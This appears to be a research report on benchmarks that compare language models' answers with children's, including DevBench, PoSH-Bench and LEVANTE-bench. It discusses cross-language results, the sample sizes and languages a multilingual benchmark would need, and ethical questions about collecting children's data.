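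The team's DevBench results are another example of how testing methods affect scores. In the 2024 paper, LLaVA 1.6 with a Mistral language model scored 0.910 on grammar (lower is better), no better than an untrained model, and chose the right picture 21% of the time. In the 2026 paper, it scored 0.538 and was right 65% of the time. The model appears to be the same in both papers, so the improvement probably came from how the researchers extracted its answers.

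### Other developmental tests in English

In 2024, Tan and colleagues compared DevBench with 13 other benchmarks and found children's data in only one of those 13, ModelVsBaby, which compares how models and two-year-olds recognise objects.

Zorro, the grammar test mentioned earlier, covers 13 grammatical phenomena in English but includes no children's answers, so Feng and colleagues used vocabulary to compare their models with children. The BabyView families filled in vocabulary questionnaires about every three months, and the researchers compared the age at which children learned each word with how well the models predicted that word. The two were related, so the models' predictions carry some information about which words children find easy. This comparison covers only vocabulary, in English-speaking families.

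PoSH-Bench is a newer English test built around the long-running "poverty of the stimulus" argument in linguistics. The argument is that children hear too little evidence to work out certain rules of grammar from their input alone, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested models on four such rules, with 500 minimal pairs for each of nine sentence types.

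Two of the rules govern yes/no questions and words such as "himself". A third limits where a question word can come from, and rules out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The fourth limits when "want to" can become "wanna". English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", although "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine.

Their transformer models, the design behind most current language models, improved on three of the four rules as the training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. Accuracy on "wanna", for example, rose from 65% to 92%. Accuracy on yes/no questions stayed close to guessing, moving from 55% to 52%, although children apply this rule consistently from about four and a half. The models' poor performance on these questions fits the earlier finding that small models tend to form questions by word order alone. Removing the few sentences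 that directly demonstrated the rules made no consistent difference, which suggests that the models learned what they did from other kinds of sentences.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learn less efficiently than children. But they took the children's results from older studies that used other methods, and they warn against comparing the numbers directly. A child who has to produce a question does something quite different from a model that compares two written sentences. The benchmark also won't work unchanged in other languages, many of which have nothing like "wanna" or the English way of forming questions.

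In their study of "a" and "the", Vázquez Martínez and Yang compared models with children more directly by putting the models at the exact points in conversations where children had chosen an article. If a mother mentions "a gate" and the child then talks about the gate, the child can keep "a" or switch to "the". Children switched in 23% of such cases, and adults talking to each other in 22%. Two of the small models switched in over 43%. Another model agreed with 90% of the children's choices but still failed the switching test, so a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a learner uses the articles in conversation as children do.

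They cite another case in which children learning English are slower. Children learning Italian or Mandarin use sentence subjects much as adults do at about age two, while children learning English take until about four.

### LEVANTE-bench

LEVANTE-bench, also led by Alvin Tan, uses 309,108 responses from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12: 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The Colombian group is largest because many children there took only some of the tasks.

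Two of the six tasks test language, using the vocabulary and sentence items described earlier. The other four cover mathematics, matrix reasoning, mental rotation, and understanding what other people believe and feel. Since the same children usually took several tasks, researchers can compare how hard the tasks are without worrying that each had a different sample.

The team tested 19 open models and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In English, each model answered each item at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The models generally did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, and poorly on matrix reasoning. All were roughly at chance on mental rotation.

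Tan and colleagues compared models with children at three levels of detail.

Task difficulty for larger models correlated more strongly with task difficulty for children, but even for the commercial models this correlation was weaker than the one between two halves of the sample of children. Each correlation has only six points, one per task, so a single unusual task has a large effect. Very low scores on mental rotation and very high scores on vocabulary seem to account for much of the gap.

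Within a task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, fractions and multiplication were especially hard for children, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. The types of sentence that were hard for children and for models matched more closely. The researchers couldn't calculate a correlation in mathematics for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because both models got every item right, which left no mistakes to show which questions were harder for them.

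The researchers compared the wrong options that models and children chose. They grouped the children by ability because the adaptive tests gave harder questions to stronger children. In mathematics, sentence understanding and the task about other people's beliefs, larger models' errors were closer to those of stronger children, and the smallest models' errors were closer to those of weaker children. Tan and colleagues describe this as a replication of DevBench, but it is only a partial one, because DevBench found the pattern in vocabulary and the vocabulary task in LEVANTE-bench did not show it.

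LEVANTE-bench also scores wrong answers differently from DevBench. It uses the same kind of divergence but calculates it from a model's actual choices over repeated runs, with no exponent to adjust them. If a model never chooses an option, the benchmark gives that option a share of one in a trillion, because a share of zero would make the divergence infinite.

This makes the score very sensitive to options that a model never picks. In the invented item above, where 30% of people made a mistake, a model that always chose the correct picture would have a divergence of about 7.4, compared with 0.10 for the model in the example. Ten runs are also too few to detect rare choices reliably. A model that chooses a picture 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs, and the score would then treat that picture as almost impossible for the model. Tan and colleagues note that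 more runs would give better estimates but take more computing time.

The same feature may partly explain why large models match strong children. A model that is nearly always right will diverge much more from children who often choose wrong options than from children who rarely do. As in DevBench, a model can match children of a certain level well without making their particular mistakes.

### Results in German and Spanish

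Tan and colleagues tested the models in German and Spanish using LEVANTE's professional translations of the items, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the general instructions on how to respond. Across the tasks, models that were accurate in English also tended to be accurate in German and Spanish. But many models scored lower on vocabulary in those two languages than in English, and some scored lower on mathematics.

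Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are robust across languages. That seems fair for accuracy, at least in three European languages with a great deal of text online. The models' lower vocabulary scores are harder to interpret. LEVANTE advises against ranking countries by their children's scores, but Tan and colleagues argue that a model presented as multilingual should do equally well in every language, so its scores can be compared directly. Testing the same model in each language does avoid the problem of different samples of children, but the translated words can still differ in difficulty, as "suede" and *Wildleder* do.

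Differences in instructions could also affect the scores. Before the main study, the team tried many wordings of the task, and the accuracy of one small model, Qwen 0.8B, ranged from 48% to 84% on the same vocabulary items. Asking small models to reason step by step often made them worse, partly because they used up their allotted text before answering. A small model's lower score in Spanish might therefore come from the translated instructions and not from its knowledge of Spanish words.

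The German and Spanish results include only accuracy, so they don't show whether a model tested in either language resembles children who speak it. A model could be equally accurate in both languages and still make the same mistakes as German-speaking children in both.

The existing runs could not fully answer this question because some models answered each German and Spanish item only once. A single answer doesn't show how often a model would choose each option. Researchers would need to repeat each item many times, as they did in English, and compare the models' answers with those of children tested in the same language.

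Tan and colleagues tested the models on English items but appear to have compared them with children from all three countries combined. If so, two thirds of the children had taken the tasks in Spanish. This would matter little for a matrix puzzle, but for vocabulary it would mean comparing a model's response to an English word mainly with children's responses to its Spanish translation.

Separating the children by language would also make the results hard to interpret, because the data for each language come from one country and one test setting. If a model resembled the German group most closely, the reason might be the German language, the children's schooling, or help from a parent, since these children took the tests at home. The current data can't distinguish these possibilities.

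The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Tan and colleagues had no text-producing vision-language model trained on children's experience, and no copies saved during the training of the models they tested. Their results therefore describe how finished commercial and open models answer, and give little evidence about whether any of them learned as a child does. The test items are public on GitHub, so some models may have been trained on them. Tan and colleagues consider this less important because accuracy isn't their main interest, but a model that had memorised the right answers would make fewer mistakes, which would also distort the comparison of wrong answers.

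OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this study, so the poor results on mental rotation and matrix reasoning may already be out of date. But stronger models may not be more useful for comparison with children. A model that answers every vocabulary item correctly in all three languages shows the same response pattern in each, while six-year-olds in Bogotá and Leipzig may still confuse different pictures.

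## The data a multilingual version of DevBench would need

Most of the work of making DevBench multilingual would be collecting children's answers to each item. But some of its seven tasks would need far less new data than others, and a few may not be worth rebuilding.

### What each task needs

The amount of work needed depends heavily on the language. Spanish already has transcripts, vocabulary questionnaires and LEVANTE's test data from Colombia. For Tseltal, researchers have recorded children at home and tested which words infants recognise, but LEVANTE neither offers the language nor is preparing it.

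| Task | What can stay | What needs rebuilding | Spanish data to start from | Tseltal data to start from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | Procedure, some pictures | Words, recordings, picture pairs | None from LEVANTE, whose tasks start at age 5 | The study of infants' word recognition |
| Visual vocabulary | Four-picture format, some pictures | Words, many wrong pictures | LEVANTE answers, ages 5 to 12 | None known |
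| Test for Reception of Grammar | Four-picture format | Sentences, most pictures | LEVANTE answers to a similar task, ages 5 to 12 | None known |
| Winoground | Photographs | Captions, adults' ratings | None from LEVANTE | None known |
| Word association | Procedure | Cue words, all answers | None from LEVANTE | None known |
| Visual object categorization | Everything | Nothing essential | Existing data from French infants | Existing data from French infants |
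| THINGS | Everything | Nothing essential | Existing data from adults | Existing data from adults |

The looking task is fairly easy to adapt to a new language because toddlers only have to look, but the wording of the recordings can give away the answer. Suppose a Spanish-learning child sees a ball and a dog and hears "¿Dónde está la pelota?" ("Where is the ball?"). The article *la* goes with feminine nouns, so it rules out the dog (*el perro*) before the child hears *pelota*. Pairing nouns of the same gender prevents this.

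DevBench's three groups of toddlers, one of which had only 28 children, saw different items, so Tan and colleagues warn that the results can't be compared across ages. A new version could fix this by using the same words at 18, 24 and 30 months. Choosing those words would be hard for Tseltal, because the usual vocabulary checklist may work badly in a community where caregivers can't necessarily read, as Foushee and Casillas point out. Interviewers could read the list aloud, as they did in Ghana.

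In the vocabulary task, even a word that needs no translation can be easier or harder in another language. The DevBench item "flan" is an unusual word for many American children but a common dessert in Latin America. Translation can also change an item's difficulty. The item "typewriter" has a printer, sunglasses and a drumstick as the wrong pictures. Its Spanish name, *máquina de escribir*, literally means "machine for writing", which helps a child who has never seen a typewriter but may also make the printer more tempting. A Tseltal version would need mostly new items, drawn from words that children in the villages hear.

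The grammar task needs the most rebuilding, because most of its wrong pictures test English word order. The Spanish version of the sentence about the brown horse and the white dog, "El caballo marrón persigue al perro blanco", uses *al* to mark the dog as the one being chased, so the item tests a different skill. LEVANTE's Spanish sentences are a better starting point than a translation of DevBench's. Tseltal's basic order is verb, object, subject, so picture items in Tseltal could show whether children expect the first noun to be the doer even when their language usually puts the doer last.

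Specialist help must come from people who know the language. LEVANTE tells new sites to budget at least a couple of months of part-time work to check translations, plus consultants for grammar. Its central team offers a first draft but leaves the final content to the site, because the team has no expertise in the site's language or culture.

Winoground should have low priority. It has no answers from children even in English, and some of its caption pairs use the same words in English but not in translation. For example, "a horse getting wet" and "getting a horse wet" become "un caballo mojándose" and "mojando a un caballo" in Spanish. Word association data is easier to collect, since children can answer aloud without pictures or reading. But every trained model scored the same on that task as the untrained one, so researchers would need a better way to score models before asking thousands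 of children for new answers.

The two picture-only tasks can keep their existing data. A test of language learning doesn't depend on asking Tseltal-speaking adults which of three pictures is the odd one out, though the answers would be interesting. The remaining looking, vocabulary and grammar tasks need new answers in every language.

### How many children

The number of children depends on how precisely researchers want to know a response pattern. Suppose a share p of all six-year-olds would choose the candy when they hear "lollipop". A random sample of n children estimates that share with a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of:

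standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is largest when p is 0.5. At that value, researchers need 0.25 / 0.0025 = 100 answers to get it down to 0.05. If only 10% of children choose a picture, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.03.

Few young children will sit through a long test. If there are 80 items and each child answers a random 40, half of the children answer any given item, so each age group needs 200 children. With five age groups, the total is:

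children per language = answers per item × (items ÷ items per child) × age groups = 100 × (80 ÷ 40) × 5 = 1,000

This estimate is illustrative, and other choices would change it a great deal. For example, halving the standard error to 0.025 would take 4,000 children. LEVANTE's suggested trial sample can be much smaller, at about 200, because checking items takes less data than describing each wrong answer at each age.

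Even with a thousand children per language, researchers couldn't answer every question about a single item. If 30% of Spanish-speaking and 20% of German-speaking six-year-olds chose the candy, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. Researchers would have to look for patterns across many items.

Small samples also inflate the divergence score. Even if a model's shares matched those of all children in the population, they would differ by chance from the shares in a sample. With k pictures and n answers, the expected divergence is roughly (k − 1) / 2n. For four pictures, that is 0.015 with 100 answers and 0.15 with ten, which is larger than DevBench's human baseline of 0.091 for visual vocabulary. In LEVANTE-bench, Tan and colleagues left out items with fewer than ten answers in an ability group, but they could still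 include an item with exactly ten, and much of the difference measured on it between model and children might be noise.

The 1,020 children in LEVANTE's Colombian data don't necessarily meet the target for Spanish, because many of them took only some of the tasks. The tests were also adaptive, so the answers to a hard word don't represent all children of a given age. Children in a benchmark sample should get at least some of their items at random.

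Testing in schools requires a larger sample because classmates tend to answer alike. If ten children from each class answer an item and classmates' answers correlate at just 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 1,000 to 1,450 children. Following the same children as they grow up would reduce recruitment, since 200 children tested at five ages give as many answers as 1,000 tested once. But the researchers would have to wait years for the results, and some children might remember the items.

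This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to toddlers, because they can't answer 40 items and their looking times are not choices. The number of toddlers needed depends on how much their looking times vary from trial to trial, which a pilot study in each language would have to measure.

### Pairing answers with recordings

Children's answers show which words they confuse but not what they had heard before the test. If most Tseltal-learning six-year-olds miss a word, it may be hard to learn, or adults may hardly ever say it. Recordings of speech to children in the same community would help researchers distinguish between these explanations. They would also provide training text, so researchers could compare the children with a model that learned from similar speech.

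The recordings should also come from the same variety of the language. A cake is usually *torta* in Colombia, *pastel* in Mexico and *tarta* in Spain. A model trained on transcripts from Madrid could fail the Colombian item because *torta* never had that meaning in its training data, even though it had learned its own variety well.

As of December 2026, only English, Spanish and German appeared to have both more than a million words of transcribed speech to children and public data showing which pictures children chose in tests like these. Even in these three languages, the children who took the tests are generally not the ones in the recordings.

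More languages qualify if the benchmark only has to compare the order in which models and children learn words. The 27 languages and dialects in the pooled vocabulary study have both questionnaires and transcripts, which are enough for that comparison. Researchers have also given the Cross-linguistic Lexical Tasks to children in 17 languages. If those teams kept records of which wrong pictures the children chose, sharing those records would be much quicker than testing thousands of children again.

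French is probably closest to joining the three. LEVANTE is adapting its tasks to French, and CHILDES already has enough French speech to qualify. Tamil and Arabic are also on LEVANTE's list, but in 2013 CHILDES had hardly any adult speech in Tamil and none in Arabic. Tests in those languages would therefore provide children's answers but little record of the speech children hear.

Researchers could add new transcripts directly to BabyBabelLM, which Jumelet and colleagues designed as a "living resource" open to contributions from other researchers. Transcribers should use each language's ordinary script, since the BabyBabelLM team had to leave out Japanese, Greek and Persian transcripts written in Latin letters.

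### Which languages to add

If each language needs data from 1,000 children, nobody will build this benchmark for hundreds of languages. Kidd and Garcia prioritize covering more languages, because languages are disappearing and researchers can't study how children learn a language once it is gone. Studying only familiar languages also limits what researchers can discover. Kidd and Garcia list features with too little acquisition research, including tone and polysynthesis, in which a single long word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. They also include features suggested by Dan Slobin, such as how specific a language's verbs are.

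In *We need a comparative approach to language acquisition*, Christiansen, Kallens and Trecca (2022) agree that research on understudied languages is urgent. But they argue that wider coverage isn't enough without systematic comparison, and that well-studied languages still have much to contribute. Kidd and Garcia describe their approach as comparing languages from different families, languages within one family, and varieties of a single language.

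Neither side has published a list of ten languages for a benchmark, but their arguments suggest very different ones. A list that put coverage first might look like this:

| Language | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Tseltal (Mexico) | Doer last, very specific verbs |
| Eastern Chatino (Mexico) | Many tones |
| Inuktitut (Canada) | Polysynthesis |
| Shipibo-Konibo (Peru) | Ergative marking |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Homes where adults seldom address infants |
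| Kigiriama (Kenya) | Frequent passives, many noun classes |
| Chintang (Nepal) | Verbs with many parts |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | No proven relatives, many unusual sounds |
| Warlpiri (Australia) | Very free word order |
| Ghanaian Sign Language | Signs in place of speech |

The sign language would need videos instead of recordings and written sentences, so many current models couldn't take the test without changes.

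A list built for comparison could consist of five pairs, each chosen for one main difference:

| Pair | Difference to test |
|---|---|
| Danish and Norwegian | How clearly speakers pronounce consonants |
| Spanish and French | Whether speakers can leave out the subject |
| Mandarin and Cantonese | The number of tones |
| Sesotho and Kiswahili | Whether speakers can ask "Who cooked the food?" in the active |
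| Warlpiri and Light Warlpiri | The effect of mixing in English and Kriol |

Light Warlpiri is a young language that combines Warlpiri with English and Kriol, an English-based creole. Warlpiri is the only language on both lists.

Results from the comparison list are easier to interpret. If Danish and Norwegian toddlers looked at different pictures, there would be few possible causes, whereas Inuktitut and Yélî Dnye differ in almost everything. But the list can test only differences someone has already thought of. Kidd and Garcia accept such comparisons, both in Scandinavia and among the Mayan languages, which also have enough fieldwork. They object to limiting research to well-studied languages, because theories based on familiar languages may fail elsewhere.

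Sample size matters more here than either side's theory. Yélî Dnye has only a few thousand speakers and Light Warlpiri a few hundred, so 1,000 children would be hard to recruit for either language. Tseltal has over half a million speakers, which is enough to recruit that many. Testing every child in a small community would eliminate sampling error, but might still produce too few answers to describe each age.

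It therefore makes sense to base the full benchmark on planned comparisons and to aim for coverage in recordings, which need fewer children and are urgent. Kidd and Garcia themselves recommend that work on an understudied language start with recordings of everyday speech. The comparisons should include large but understudied languages such as Tseltal and Kiswahili, or the benchmark would repeat much of the existing skew.

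### Who collects the data and who benefits

An acquisition sketch is a short account of how children learn a language, based on a small set of recordings. Kidd and Garcia recommend sketches as a first step, and some could grow into larger projects. They describe the Sketch Acquisition Project, whose sketches are also meant to lead to materials the community can use. In *Exploring language diversity* (2022), Pye presents sketches as a community-based way around the bottleneck of processing recordings.

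A sketch could help benchmark designers by showing which words young children use and which sentences are worth testing. It couldn't replace testing children, because a few recordings don't show how often children would choose each wrong picture. Kidd and Garcia reply to sceptics of purely descriptive research that a language also matters to its speakers, and that knowing how children normally learn it helps people develop speech assessments and teaching materials.

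Kidd and Garcia want native speakers and signers to play a major part in the research. For large languages with state support, such as Thai, they suggest partnerships between local universities and universities with a tradition of child language research. For small and marginalised communities, they propose that researchers and community members choose the questions together and train native-speaker researchers. They propose this because many Indigenous people who have worked with outside academics have seen their knowledge turned into a grammar they couldn't use and received little in return.

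They also argue that communities may want to restrict who can use their recordings, and that researchers should respect this as part of self-determination. Such restrictions can conflict with building a benchmark, because other researchers need to be able to run it. LEVANTE makes data sharing a condition of funding. Tan and colleagues released DevBench's data in anonymous form, mostly under a licence that forbids commercial use.

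A benchmark can reduce the conflict by treating answers and recordings separately. Researchers can usually publish the answers safely, because a table showing that 61 of 100 six-year-olds chose the lollipop and 28 the candy contains nobody's voice. Recordings made at home include names, arguments and visitors who never agreed to take part. These recordings could stay on a server the community controls, where approved researchers would train models and take away only the scores.

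Parents should also be asked separately whether their child's recordings can be used to train AI, because deleting a recording later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Children who were too young to agree should be able to withdraw their recordings when they are older, as far as that is still possible.

A licence doesn't settle the matter either. The BabyBabelLM team wrote to rights holders when a source had no licence. In the rare cases where they found neither a licence nor a contact, they released the text for non-commercial use only. That may be reasonable for an old website of children's stories, but it would be a poor rule for recordings from a village whose leaders were hard to reach.

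### Children who speak more than one language

Testing a multilingual child in only one language can make the child seem behind. Suppose a girl in Bogotá knows the Spanish names for 60 pictures and the English names for 50, including 30 pictures she can name in both languages. She can name 80 pictures in total, but a Spanish test would credit her with only 60 and an English test with only 50.

A bilingual child's mistakes can also have causes that monolingual children's mistakes don't. *Ropa* means "clothes" in Spanish, but a child who also speaks English might choose a picture of a rope. If researchers pooled her answers with those of monolingual children, choosing the rope would look like a slightly common mistake among Spanish-speaking children in general. If they excluded bilingual children, as many studies do, the benchmark would represent only some of the children who speak Spanish.

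A better plan is to test multilingual children in each of their languages and record roughly how much they hear of each. Researchers could then compare them with bilingual models trained on similar proportions of each language. A separate sample of 1,000 children for every pair of languages would be unaffordable, especially in a city like Accra, where infants hear many different combinations. The analysis would have to pool children with different combinations and treat exposure to each language as a matter of degree.

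Two LEVANTE sites may help. LEVANTE's *University of Cape Coast Ghana* describes a plan to adapt the tasks for children aged 6 to 12 and study how the language they are taught in affects their learning. A team in Zurich is studying how children in multilingual settings learn to read.

### What LEVANTE has delivered

LEVANTE is the likeliest source of new children's answers, but its expansion has been slower than planned:

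| Plan | Target | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 2026 | Released, from more than 1,500 children in three countries |
| Dutch and Canadian French | End of 2025 | French and Dutch still in progress in April 2026, and not on the June list of available languages |
| Tasks for ages 2 to 5 | Ready by November 2025, data collection from January 2026 | Still "planned" in June 2026 |
| New research sites | 2025 call | Eight named in April 2026 |
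| Next round of funding | Interviews in November 2026 | No winners apparently announced by early December |

LEVANTE (2026) announced the public data and a summer event to help researchers use it. Allums and colleagues had set the target for Dutch and Canadian French, and planned versions for Argentinian Spanish, Swiss German and Ghanaian English. According to LEVANTE's *Open Call for Proposals 2026* (2026), teams are adapting the tasks to French, Dutch, Arabic, Hebrew, Kannada, Daccani and Tamil. Kannada and Daccani are languages of southern India, and Daccani is closely related to Urdu. Completing all seven adaptations would raise the number of languages from three to ten, including several with a different script or a very different grammar from English.

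The Jacobs Foundation's *LEVANTE opens 2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) names the eight new sites, which join 13 existing ones. Five of the eight will collect data mostly or entirely in countries where Spanish is the main language, so the range of languages is narrower than the institutions' locations suggest. The institutions are in Switzerland, Peru, the United States, Ghana, Australia, India, Italy and Colombia, but LEVANTE's site descriptions show that the Australian team is studying children in Colombia, the Italian team works in four Latin American countries, and the Harvard team follows children in rural Peru.

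The sites in India and Ghana offer more data. The Indian site follows about 1,000 mother–child pairs and probably accounts for the work on Kannada, Daccani and Tamil. An even split between those languages would give about 330 children for each. Repeated testing could then produce enough answers if the children took all the items often enough. A second Ghanaian site follows about 700 children in a study of household air pollution. An undated post on LEVANTE's *News* page describes a trip to support piloting in Ghana.

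Tasks for younger children would fill the largest gap in LEVANTE's data for a multilingual DevBench, since most of what researchers know about early grammar concerns children under five. LEVANTE's *Milestones* (2025) describes the plan task by task. An adult would guide the child, matrix puzzles would start with smaller grids, and the theory of mind task would get extra items. Around April 2026, ten of the 13 jobs listed in the plan were complete, and the plan was four months overdue.

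LEVANTE's plan lists no changes to the vocabulary and grammar tasks, although both would start at age two. An adaptive test can give two-year-olds its easiest items, but choosing among four pictures is hard at that age. A looking task would suit the youngest children better, and the plan doesn't include one.

The 2026 funding call offers up to $6 million (US) for studies of children aged 3 to 12. Grants are capped at $250,000 for a regular project, $600,000 for a large one and $1 million in exceptional cases, so the fund could support at most ten large projects at the full amount. Applicants may propose a new language, and the call particularly encourages work in underrepresented regions. But it prioritizes studies of cause and effect and frequent measurement, and a team could do both with the existing Spanish tasks.

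The rules may also favour established researchers. Lead applicants must have held a doctorate for at least five years, and LEVANTE only reviews proposals written in English. Its *Support for Global South Scholars* offers webinars and mentoring, which should help some applicants. The foundation named the winners of the 2025 call in April 2026. On a similar timetable, the next teams would start in 2027, and tasks for a new language would have to be adapted and trialled before researchers could compare children's answers with a model's.
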